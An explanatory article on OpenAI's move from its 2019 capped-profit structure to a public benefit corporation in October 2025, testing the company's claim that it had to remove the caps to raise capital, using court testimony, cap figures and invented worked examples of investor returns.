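# Whether OpenAI Needed to Abandon Capped Profits to Raise Capital

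## What the capped-profit structure was and what replaced it

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to take money from investors. Each investor could earn up to an agreed multiple of the sum invested, and any profit beyond that belonged to the charity. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and gave everyone ordinary shares. Its leaders said they could not otherwise raise the money the company needed. Critics answered that OpenAI had already raised billions of dollars under the cap and had other ways of raising more.

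The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., has called itself the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. The for-profit started as OpenAI LP, later became a limited liability company, and is now OpenAI Group PBC.

### Why the charity could not sell shares

A share is a fraction of a company. Its owner gets that fraction of any profit the company pays out and of anything left if the company closes and settles its debts, and can usually vote for directors. Businesses that need a lot of money before they have revenue mostly raise it by selling shares.

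The nonprofit had none to sell. Its certificate of incorporation, which forms part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's registry of charities, rules out any capital stock. Striking out that one line would not have helped much. Under another clause the nonprofit's property belongs irrevocably to its charitable purposes, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a private person. If it ever shuts down, what is left must go to another charity or to a government. So the profits and the leftover assets, which are what a shareholder pays for, are things this charity may not hand over to anyone. (The terms are ordinary ones for an American charity that wants tax exemption.)

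Gifts were the remaining source of money. OpenAI (2024) put its early cash donations at $137 million. It also received computing credits and discounts worth $50 million or more each from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and $1.8 million from Amazon. By 2019 its leaders estimated that they would need about $10 billion, roughly seventy times the cash donated, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

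A charity may, however, own and run a business, and the business can have investors.

### The 2019 arrangement

OpenAI took that route on March 11, 2019. The new for-profit was a limited partnership. The nonprofit, as general partner, made the decisions, while investors and employees, as limited partners, contributed money or work and shared in the returns.

The arrangement's distinctive feature was the profit cap, the most that a given partner could ever receive. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each partner in advance (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any profits above the caps went to the nonprofit, and much of the later argument is about these residual profits. OpenAI's founders expected that the company, if it succeeded, would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it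 would owe to its investors and staff. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that somebody who put in $10 million would not reach the cap until the investment had returned $1 billion, and that some people thought the structure "limited" in name only.

The terms also gave the nonprofit's board control of the for-profit. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the partnership, and only directors without one could vote where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including on decisions about payouts. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025), quotes the clause in the operating agreement that put the duty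 to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

In the same 2019 announcement, OpenAI warned that it "may update our implementation as the world changes", while remaining committed to the mission. This warning counts against reading the announcement as a promise to keep the caps forever, but the caps' stated purpose, which was for most of the value OpenAI created to benefit everyone, also counts against reading it as permission to change them at will.

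### A capped interest and an ordinary share

The difference between what investors held before October 2025 and what they hold now is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for a claim to 1% of the for-profit's profits, with a cap of 100 times. (The 1% is an invention for the sake of the arithmetic, and the example ignores the order in which a real contract pays people.)

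- If the for-profit pays out $50 billion over its life, the investor gets $500 million. The cap plays no part, and an ordinary shareholder with 1% would get the same.
- At $100 billion the investor gets $1 billion and has reached the cap.
- At $1 trillion an ordinary shareholder with 1% would get $10 billion. The capped investor still gets $1 billion, and the other $9 billion goes to the nonprofit.

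An ordinary share pays in proportion to the holder's stake for as long as the company exists, and its price can rise with the company's value without limit. A capped interest is closer to a claim on a sum with a known maximum, so no sensible buyer would pay more for it than the amount left to be paid under the cap.

The nonprofit's residual profits, by contrast, were worth nothing in the first two cases and a great deal in the third. An ordinary shareholder collects a fixed fraction of profits in all three.

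### From the old structure to the new

| Date | Event | Nonprofit in control? | Returns capped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI incorporates as a charity | No for-profit yet | No investors yet |
| March 2019 | The nonprofit creates the for-profit | Yes | Yes |
| December 2024 | OpenAI publishes a plan to restructure (never carried out in this form) | No | No |
| May 2025 | OpenAI revises the plan | Yes | No |
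| October 2025 | OpenAI completes the conversion | Yes | No |

News of a restructuring circulated some months before OpenAI published a plan. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in response to that news on October 9, 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She had standing because OpenAI is a Delaware charity, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

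OpenAI announced the plan on December 27, 2024. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would "run and control" OpenAI's operations and business. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI mentioned the capped profit share only when describing the 2019 structure and did not say what would happen to it, though if all investors held ordinary shares, their returns would not be capped.

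On May 5, 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI changed the earlier plan so that the nonprofit would stay in control. It still intended to remove the profit caps. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published the same day, Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" would replace the capped-profit one. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) compared the two plans and found that the nonprofit's control was the only key difference.

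The size of the nonprofit's stake took longer to settle. In September, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, by board chair Bret Taylor (2025), said that the nonprofit would keep control and now also hold equity worth more than $100 billion. The conversion closed on October 28, 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, with conditions, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the conversion in court.

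### What a public benefit corporation is

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Delaware law requires its directors to balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company's conduct materially affects. Altman named the rival AI developer Anthropic and the clothing company Patagonia as other examples.

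The duty to balance mission and profit is weaker than the rule in the old operating agreement, which put the mission above profit in every decision. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) may trade one against the other. The attorneys general restored the mission's priority for safety and security decisions, on which the directors of OpenAI's PBC may consider only the mission.

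The law on PBCs neither limits what shareholders can earn nor requires a charity to be in charge. Becoming a PBC therefore left both questions in the table open, and OpenAI had to settle each separately in the terms of the deal.

### Who owns what

As of the closing, the nonprofit held 26% of the for-profit, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft, an investor since 2019, held roughly 27%, which OpenAI (2025) valued at about $135 billion. Both valuations imply that the whole company was worth around $500 billion, so the remaining 47%, held by other investors and by current and former employees, was worth about $235 billion.

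The nonprofit also received a warrant, which gives it the right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

All these holders now own the same kind of stock. The conversion let OpenAI offer uncapped shares to new investors, and it also removed the caps for earlier investors, who had put in money on the understanding that their returns would be limited. OpenAI had negotiated the caps partner by partner, so at least in principle it could have treated new and earlier investors differently.

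Each existing holder's percentage shrinks when OpenAI sells new shares. Microsoft's had already fallen from 32.5% through the funding rounds just before the conversion. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a further $122 billion round, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, the round alone would have reduced the nonprofit's stake from 26% to about 22%. A smaller stake can still be worth more if the company's value rises enough. The nonprofit's tax filing, which The New York Times obtained, lists its equity at the end of 2025 as $140.2 billion, plus rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

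The nonprofit lost the residual profits in the exchange. Taylor (2025) defends the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone* by arguing that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and he announces a $25 billion commitment to health research and to defences against AI's risks.

### Why caps and control are separate

The caps limited how much money an investor could take out of OpenAI. They were separate from control, the power to choose the people who run the company, so OpenAI could have changed either one without the other. Its December 2024 plan would have given up both, but the plan that went through gave up only the caps.

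The nonprofit's control is also legally separate from its equity stake. It comes from Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the for-profit's directors, rather than from the nonprofit's 26% stake, which would give it only a minority vote in an ordinary company. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit keeps this right for as long as it holds the Class N stock, and the for-profit needs its written approval to rewrite the mission, to sell the company or, with narrow exceptions, to create other shares that vote on directors. OpenAI can therefore keep selling ordinary shares and shrinking the nonprofit's stake without affecting the nonprofit's right to appoint directors. Under the old structure, the nonprofit also had full control despite a small stake. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025),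 by a group of critics who had campaigned against the original plan, cites 2023 reporting that the nonprofit held only about 2% of the equity, apart from its right to the residual profits.

The value of the nonprofit's present control is disputed. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, which *Not For Private Gain* counts among the real gains over the December 2024 plan. But it considers the new arrangement a significant step down from the old one, under which the nonprofit managed the for-profit directly. The other shareholders can now also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The two boards consist almost entirely of the same people. At the closing, only one of the nonprofit's directors, the committee's chair Zico Kolter, did not also sit on the for-profit's board, and the attorneys general required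 a second such director within a year.

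## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Since December 2024 OpenAI has explained the end of the caps to the public, to its employees and in court, and it has not always given the same reason. It helps to establish what OpenAI said before testing whether it had to drop the caps.

### What OpenAI said

OpenAI first made its case in its restructuring plan of December 27, 2024. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion, but major companies were now investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI concluded that it once again had to raise more than it had imagined. It wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Conventional equity means ordinary shares. "Structural bespokeness" is vaguer and could refer to the caps, the charity's control of the company, or the difficulty of reading unusual contracts.

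OpenAI made a fuller statement in a court filing on April 9, 2025. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later started the rival developer xAI, had sued the company and was trying to stop the restructuring. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its structure "poses challenges" in attracting investment and in hiring and keeping skilled staff. It said that every significant competitor could offer conventional equity, while its own capped profit interests were "less familiar". It also pointed to conditions that investors had attached to its latest funding rounds, and warned that competitors would benefit if the restructuring stopped. Although OpenAI's lawyers were writing to win a case, their wording is milder than December's. They wrote that a new structure would let OpenAI "better compete for capital and top talent", which is a weaker claim than saying that it could not raise the capital otherwise.

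In a May 5 letter to employees, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that making its services available to all of humanity would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually cost trillions. He wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but did not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He did not mention the cost when discussing the caps. By September, OpenAI was again citing the need for capital, saying that the recapitalization would "enable us to raise the capital required to accomplish our mission".

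Musk's suit went to trial in the spring of 2026. Taylor testified that the new company "can attract a broad range of investment", which "significantly derisks" the mission, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Altman made a stronger claim. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that he argued that shifting to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. But OpenAI made that shift in 2019 by creating a for-profit with caps, so someone could accept Altman's argument and still think the caps should have stayed.

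The verdict in Musk's lawsuit does not settle whether OpenAI needed to abandon capped profits to raise capital. The judge accepted the advisory jury's finding for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. But those claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose, and OpenAI argued, among other things, that Musk had sued too late.

### The argument from many developers

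Altman did not explain why the number of AGI developers should matter to the caps. One explanation is that the caps were meant to stop a small group of investors from owning a large part of the world's wealth if a single company built AGI and took most of the profits. If many companies share the profits, perhaps none of them will earn enough for its investors to reach such a cap, so capping profits would no longer be worthwhile.

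This argument doesn't show that OpenAI needed to drop the caps. A cap that investors never expect to reach costs them nothing, so it gives them no reason to hold back their money. At most, Altman's point would show that OpenAI could safely drop the caps, and it is also hard to reconcile with the December statement. On the day the letter appeared, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) objected in *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit control* that if investors were pushing to remove the caps, as press reports suggested, they presumably saw some real chance of hitting them. He also noted that the less the caps matter, the less the nonprofit gives up and the less anyone has to pay it in return.

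The two positions are not flatly contradictory. An investor may think the cap unlikely to matter and still pay less for a stake that lacks the very best outcomes. Unfamiliarity may also put people off by itself, since an unusual contract takes longer to value and may be harder to resell. (Lovely found it hard to imagine that complexity bothered investors more than the caps did, but that is his judgement and he had no direct evidence for it.)

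Altman's sentence is better read as a claim about need. When only one company has a serious chance of building AGI, an investor who wants a share of AGI has to take that company's terms. With several such companies, the investor can buy uncapped shares in one of the others. This is close to what OpenAI had argued in court a month earlier, and it could be tested by looking at whether investors treated Anthropic or xAI as substitutes for OpenAI and whether the cap swayed their choice. OpenAI's own comparisons with those companies are of little help. In April 2025 it told Fortune (2025) that it was adopting "the same structure" as Anthropic and xAI, but it meant the public benefit corporation, a form that does not determine whether profits are capped.

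### What "needed" could mean

Taken strictly, "needed" means that investors would not have supplied the money while the caps stayed. OpenAI came close to saying this in its December statement, and it also told California that investors had declined. But it limited the statement to "this scale of capital", so Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 does not refute it. Refuting it would require tens of billions of dollars or more from investors who expected the caps to last.

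A weaker meaning is that OpenAI could have raised the money with the cap in place, but more slowly or at a worse price. If investors would pay $40 billion for a tenth of the company in ordinary shares, but only $30 billion for the same tenth with a cap (both figures are invented), OpenAI could still raise $40 billion by selling a little over 13%. The cap would not prevent the raise, but it would leave existing holders with a smaller share of the company. Whether removing it was worthwhile would then depend on how that cost compared with what the nonprofit lost. Taylor's "derisks" fits this meaning better than the strict one, and so does "poses challenges".

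Or OpenAI might have raised very large sums with caps and still fallen behind its rivals. In the April filing, it named Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI as companies spending billions on AI and competing with it for scarce computing power. In this sense, the amount OpenAI needs is not fixed, because it grows whenever a rival raises more. Critics also object that winning a competition is not the charity's purpose. To test the claim, one would have to estimate how much less OpenAI could have raised with caps, and then judge whether it would have lost its place among the leading developers as a result.

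Ordinary shares do not guarantee enough money either. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had lowered its target for a new round by $10 billion after some investors cut their commitments in an AI sell-off. The caps had been gone for a year by then. So if OpenAI had run short of money in 2025, that alone would not have proved that the caps were to blame. Testing the claim requires comparing how much OpenAI could have raised with and without the caps.

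### Five propositions

OpenAI's case for restructuring contains at least five propositions, and some could be true while others are false.

| Proposition | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI needed far more capital | Costs well beyond its revenue and existing funds | Evidence that it could pursue its mission for much less |
| Caps on new money would have kept it from raising that capital | Investors who turned down capped terms, or offered far less, because of the cap | Rounds of similar size from investors who accepted caps and had no promise of their removal |
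| Caps on old money had to go too | Earlier investors with the power to block uncapped shares, or new investors who insisted on equal terms for all | Contracts that let OpenAI sell uncapped shares and leave the earlier caps alone |
| Nonprofit control had to go | Investors who refused to invest under it | Large investments with the nonprofit still in control |
| OpenAI could not staff itself without ordinary shares | Candidates who declined, or employees who left, because of capped interests | Success in hiring against the same rivals on capped terms |

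The need for capital is the easiest of these to accept. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 67 times as much computing power as training its 2020 predecessor, according to the April filing. Taylor told the jury that OpenAI was "decidedly not profitable" and not cash-flow-positive, according to Lopatto's (2026) live report from the courtroom. Lopatto and Field (2026) report that Altman testified the company had raised about $175 billion in investment, which is more than seventeen times the 2019 estimate.

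The $10 billion estimate, however, was for building AGI, while the hundreds of billions in Altman's letter were for providing AI services to everybody. Altman testified that the demand for computing power from 2023 came from both research and models in public use. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, said at the trial that OpenAI needed the computing power for its products but not necessarily for its mission. The company that OpenAI had become by 2025 clearly needed far more capital, but it is harder to say whether the charity's mission required a company of that size.

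The most obvious evidence about new money is ambiguous. OpenAI raised its largest capped rounds when a restructuring was already expected, and in the April filing it described terms that protected investors if it failed to simplify its capital structure. Critics can cite these rounds as proof that investors would accept caps, but OpenAI can answer that investors accepted them only because they expected the caps to be removed. The sums raised after the conversion are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's revenue and the market's enthusiasm for AI changed along with the share terms.

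Removing the caps on earlier investors' profits needs a separate justification, because those investors had already put in their money and lifting their caps could not directly raise more. It could help only if they could otherwise block the new shares, or if new investors refused to join a company where different holders had different kinds of claim. OpenAI made neither argument in the December plan or the May letter, and in the April filing it wrote about the difficulty of attracting "new investment". Investors who demanded a simpler capital structure may have wanted everyone to hold the same kind of share, or they may have wanted only that their own shares be ordinary ones.

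Events have largely settled the proposition about control. In the December plan, OpenAI complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) replied the following April that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the charitable purpose. It also said that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its capital structure required ending nonprofit control. OpenAI kept that control and still announced its $122 billion round, so investors evidently accepted it, though they might not have accepted the older, tighter form.

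The episode also gives some reason to be cautious about the rest of OpenAI's case. OpenAI had presented ending nonprofit control and switching to ordinary shares as parts of one plan for raising "the necessary capital", but ending nonprofit control turned out to be unnecessary.

### The argument about hiring

OpenAI competes for a small number of researchers and engineers, and stock is a large part of what its rivals can offer them. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025), in the Harvard Law Review, describes AI startups as unusually dependent on scarce talent and treats people paid in equity as a force in these companies' governance alongside ordinary stockholders. In the April filing, OpenAI argued that conventional equity attracts employees "who want a stake in the enterprise they're helping to build". David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits who testified for Musk, partly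 agreed. According to Luciano-Adams, he testified that taking on for-profit investors can create equity to attract talent, but that the nonprofit's economic interests still need protection.

OpenAI had designed the capped interests to help it hire, however. In announcing the structure in 2019, it said that capped returns would let it "attract employees with startup-like equity", a line that Not for Private Gain quotes against it. Capped interests could clearly be worth having. By April 2025 OpenAI had thousands of employees and a valuation of $300 billion. Todor Markov, a former researcher who backed a court brief against OpenAI that month, told Fortune that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

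This is weaker evidence about a recruit in 2025 than it looks. People who joined early received their interests when the company was worth far less and had years of growth ahead of them. A later recruit would want to know how much growth the cap still allowed and would compare the offer with plain stock from a competitor, probably without the lawyers and analysts that a large fund can use. Unfamiliarity may therefore have hurt OpenAI more in hiring than in fundraising. The number of declined offers, the reasons candidates gave, and any extra cash OpenAI had to pay to make up for the caps would show the size of this effect. OpenAI gave no such figures in the filing.

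Even good figures would support only part of what OpenAI did. In principle, it could have given employees ordinary shares or higher caps and left the investors' caps in place. Investors might well have resented employees getting better terms, but OpenAI did not make that argument.

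## Working out when a cap would put an investor off

A cap that investors never expect to reach does not put them off, so it matters how high OpenAI's caps were. The 100-times limit of 2019 did not apply to every investor, though commentators often treat it as if it did.

### How high the caps were

Only the first round had the limit of 100 times the investment. OpenAI called it "commensurate with the risks in front of us", though TechCrunch thought 10 or 20 times might have worked as well. An exhibit from Musk's trial lists $50 million from the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, $50 million from the foundation of LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, $20 million from the University of Michigan and smaller sums from others, according to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*. It also lists a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion for Michigan,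 exactly 100 times its investment.

A target redemption amount is a cap expressed in dollars. The word "target" is misleading, because OpenAI had no duty to reach the figure.

Microsoft was not part of the first round, as Fortune (2019) reported, and its caps were far lower. Microsoft's terms for each round, given below, come from Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned digest of the court filings.

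| Investor and date | Sum invested | Target redemption amount | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, first round | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |

Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits by then, which fits. A better check on the digest is a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent to its board in January 2023. The memo gives a figure of $92 billion, which is the sum of the digest's three amounts for Microsoft. The technology news site GeekWire, which followed the court's audio stream, reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the memo during Nadella's testimony.

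If the $92 billion is the total of three caps, it was the most Microsoft could collect on its $13 billion before any yearly increases in the caps, or about seven times its money. We can infer little from it about what Microsoft expected to collect, although GeekWire described it as a projected return and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called it a goal. Nadella told Molo that he might as well write "zero" or "negative" in its place, according to Luciano-Adams.

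David Schizer testified that paying every holder in full would have taken $275 billion under the 2023 terms. Microsoft's share of that was a third. The nonprofit had its own capped claim of $6.08 billion, in return for intellectual property with a stated value of $60.8 million. The claim was 100 times the stated value, the same multiple as in the first round, although Schizer questioned whether the sum was fair. The largest claim, which Ithildin puts at $150 billion, belonged to Aestas, the company through which OpenAI's employees held their interests. If the $275 billion includes Aestas's claim, about $27 billion remained for outside investors other than Microsoft.

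The residual profits began only after all these payments, so OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion before the nonprofit received more than its $6.08 billion.

### The escalator

The amounts were also due to grow by 20% a year from 2025, but accounts of the clause differ in important ways. GeekWire cites a footnote in Smith's memo and mentions only the 20% increase. Luciano-Adams reports that Microsoft's amount also rose with inflation, and that the increases ran until Microsoft had received the full sum. Ithildin mentions the increase only for the $60 billion from 2023.

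Before inflation, four 20% increases would take Microsoft's total to about $191 billion if they applied to all of it, or about $156 billion if they applied only to the 2023 money. Molo said the increases would more than double the $92 billion in less than four years, so he was assuming that they applied to the whole total.

An investor would want such a clause because a fixed multiple gives a lower annual return the longer the investor has to wait. Six times the money after ten years is a return of 19.6% a year. After twenty years it is only 9.4% a year, which many investors could hope to earn from far safer companies. A cap that rises by 20% a year removes most of this penalty for waiting.

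The clause could also have made the caps almost impossible to reach. If every holder's amount was rising, OpenAI would have had to pay out more than $55 billion (20 per cent of $275 billion) in the first year just to stop the total from growing. Its annualised revenue, before costs, was about $25 billion in the spring of 2026, according to The Next Web. Schizer testified that the increases came at the expense of the residual profits.

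### An invented investor

The holder of a capped interest receives whichever of two amounts is smaller:

payout = the smaller of (stake × value of the company) and (cap multiple × sum invested)

"Value of the company" here means everything the company eventually pays out, or what buyers will pay for the right to it.

Here is how that feeds into a decision to invest. All the numbers are invented, except that $300 billion was OpenAI's valuation in the spring of 2025. An investor is thinking of buying in at that valuation and wants 15% a year for ten years. Since 1.15 multiplied by itself ten times is about 4.05, the investment has to return 4.05 times the money on average. The investor sees four possible outcomes:

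- a 50% chance that the company ends up worth nothing;
- a 30% chance that it is worth $600 billion, or twice the money;
- a 15% chance that it is worth $3 trillion, or ten times the money;
- a 5% chance that it is worth $15 trillion, or fifty times the money.

With no cap, the expected multiple is 0.3 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 50 = 4.6. That is higher than 4.05, so the investor buys. A cap of 100 times changes nothing, because none of the outcomes reaches it. But a cap of 10 times cuts the best outcome from 50 to 10, and the expected multiple drops to 0.6 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.6, so the investor does not buy at a $300 billion valuation.

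More than half of the uncapped figure (2.5 out of 4.6) came from an outcome with a one-in-twenty chance. This is normal in venture investing, where a few enormous successes make up for the losses on other investments. A cap can therefore greatly reduce the expected return on an investment that will probably never reach it.

The investor who turns down $300 billion with the cap would still invest at a lower valuation. Without a cap, the investor would accept a valuation of up to $341 billion (300 × 4.6 ÷ 4.05). With the ten-times cap, the highest acceptable valuation is about $88 billion, well below the roughly $193 billion that a proportional reduction would give.

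Suppose the investor puts in $3 billion. The cap is then $30 billion, whatever the valuation. At a lower valuation the investor gets a larger stake, but this raises the return only if the company ends up worth $600 billion, because in the two best outcomes the investor already collects the full $30 billion. Those two outcomes together have a 20% chance and pay ten times the investment, so they contribute 2.0 to the expected multiple. The other 2.05 has to come from the 30% chance of a $600 billion company, which requires the valuation to fall to about $88 billion (0.3 × 600 ÷ 88 is roughly 2.05).

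So OpenAI can still raise the money, but on much worse terms. To raise $30 billion it would have to sell about 34% of the company with the cap, against about 9% without it. Who pays for the difference depends on how things turn out:

| Company ends up worth | Uncapped investors receive | Investors capped at 10 times receive |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $53 billion | $205 billion |
| $3 trillion | $264 billion | $300 billion |
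| $15 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $300 billion |

In the best case, the capped investors take far less than ordinary shareholders would have, and the nonprofit gets the difference. In the other two cases they take more, at the expense of everyone who already held a stake. Investors facing a low cap ask for compensation in advance, and they collect it when the company does only moderately well.

### Where dear becomes unobtainable

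The same investor would react to other caps as follows.

| Cap | Expected multiple at $300 billion | Highest acceptable valuation |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 100 times | 4.6 | $341 billion |
| 20 times | 3.1 | $207 billion |
| 10 times | 2.6 | $88 billion |
| 6 times | 1.8 | No valuation is low enough |

An investor with an even chance of losing everything would reject a cap of six times, however cheap the stake. The average return could be at most half the cap, or three times the investment, which is below the required 4.05. The lowest cap this investor could accept is the required multiple divided by the chance of getting anything back, which is 4.05 ÷ 0.5, or about 8.1. A cap above roughly 44 times makes no difference to this investor. As the cap falls from 44 to 8.1, capital becomes steadily more expensive for OpenAI, but it becomes unobtainable only below 8.1.

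These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the chance of total loss is 20% instead of 50%, the lowest acceptable cap falls to about 5.1 times the investment. If the chance stays at 50% but the investor is paid back in five years, it falls to about 4 times. On this arithmetic, OpenAI's 2019 plan to lower the caps as it made progress was reasonable, since a company can offer a lower cap when investing in it is less risky.

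But the price matters too. If the investor expects to receive nothing in place of the $15 trillion outcome, a ten-times cap does not reduce the expected return. That return is only 2.1 times the investment, however, so this more cautious investor would never have invested at a $300 billion valuation. Investors accept a very high valuation largely because they hope for the outcomes that a low cap cuts off, so a company trying to raise money at such a valuation is badly placed to impose a low cap.

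Microsoft accepted a cap of six times its money on two investments totalling $12 billion. It may have thought its odds were better than the invented ones, and the larger investment had the escalator. According to Ithildin, Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI also gave it benefits that no cap applied to, including exclusive cloud computing rights and rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology. Nadella had written in an internal email in 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (He also testified that Microsoft had spent considerable sums beyond the $13 billion, which would make its real multiple lower than seven.) A pension fund or a venture firm would get only the capped payout, so Microsoft's acceptance isn't good evidence of what they would have accepted.

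### Zingales's argument

Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, opposed the restructuring. He argued that a cap of 100 times the capital invested does not really constrain OpenAI's ability to raise funds, and concluded that the change must be meant to escape the requirement to use AI for the benefit of humanity.

He is right about a cap of that size. For someone who buys in at a $300 billion valuation to make 100 times their money, the company would have to be worth $30 trillion, about six times as much as any company had been worth by the time of the conversion. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) doubted that Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, who was putting in $30 billion, could make 100 times his money after starting so late. Son is an extremely optimistic investor, and had said that four companies would make trillion-dollar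 profits from AI. If OpenAI became one of them, earned $1 trillion every year, and was valued at 25 times its profits, it would be worth $25 trillion. A stake bought at $300 billion would then have grown 83-fold, which is still below the cap.

Zingales treated the first round's cap of 100 times as the cap of the whole structure, which weakens his argument. Microsoft got a cap of 20 times a few months after OpenAI announced the arrangement, and one of six times by 2021. An investor who bought in at a valuation of $300 billion with a six-times cap would reach it when the company was worth $1.8 trillion. By March 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, 2.8 times the purchase valuation, so that investor would have been almost halfway to the cap after about a year (ignoring dilution from new shares). Someone who foresaw growth like this had good reason to dislike a low cap. OpenAI could in principle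 have gone back to offering 100 times, and then Zingales's point would have applied, but his argument does not show that investors would have accepted the caps OpenAI was offering by 2021 without concern.

The 100-times cap did eventually matter for the first investors. They had bought in at a valuation of about $1 billion, according to the research firm Sacra, and had made 86 times their money on paper when the venture firm Thrive Capital planned to buy shares at a valuation of $86 billion. People who bought in 2021 had made 4.3 times their money. Microsoft was in a similar position by the time of the conversion, when it received shares worth about $135 billion. Its old cap would have been about $110 billion before inflation, even with one 20% increase on the whole amount.

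Advisor Perspectives wrote that early backers such as Khosla Ventures, Infosys and Peter Thiel stood to gain even more than Son from lifting the cap. Those gains explain why existing holders might have pressed for the change, but not why new investors would have declined to invest without it.

### Objections to the structure at any height of cap

Even a cap of 1,000 times would have left an investor with some worries, such as the order in which OpenAI paid people. Microsoft had a right to 75% of the profits until it recovered its investment and to 49% after that, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler. 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) reports that Michigan ranked ahead of Microsoft. A new investor in 2025 would have had to work out where it ranked among claims of $275 billion or more, which were on different terms and probably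 still growing. Holders of a single class of ordinary shares don't have this problem, because each share receives the same dividend on the same day.

An investor who wants the money back early may prefer a capped interest to a share if the capped interest comes with the right to be paid before other investors. OpenAI could offer this priority to win over an investor who disliked the cap. But it can do so only a limited number of times, and each time leaves the next investor in a worse position.

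The contracts were also unfamiliar. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that the capped-profit structure was "surprising and interesting" and that he had never seen one before, as GeekWire reported. Microsoft had to do extensive technical, financial, legal and governance checks before it could commit. Fortune (2023) still described the terms of the $10 billion deal as complicated. Even in 2026, The Next Web's coverage of the trial misread Michigan's $2 billion target redemption amount as the current worth of its stake. That amount is a maximum under the old contract, not a market price for the shares that replaced it.

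Novelty alone probably would not have lost OpenAI much investment, though. In June 2019, three months after OpenAI announced the structure, Scott and Microsoft's finance chief asked their board to approve the first $1 billion, and the deal went through in July. Lawyers take about as long to read an unusual contract for a $10 million investment as for a $10 billion one, so novelty should put off small investors more than large ones, and OpenAI was looking for very large ones.

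The difficulty of resale is more serious. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out the rules for employees, but investors' contracts may have differed. A holder could not sell any part of an interest without the company's prior consent. The seller had to supply a lawyer's opinion, or enough information for the company's own lawyers to check the sale, and had to cover the company's reasonable expenses. A sale that broke these rules was void.

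Unless the company agreed otherwise, the buyer also took over the seller's economic terms, so a cap could leave the seller with little future profit to sell. If a buyer had paid a first-round investor 86 times the original price, the buyer could have received at most 100 times that price, a gain of 16% before any increase from the escalator. A sensible buyer would have offered much less, so the seller could not have collected all of the paper profit.

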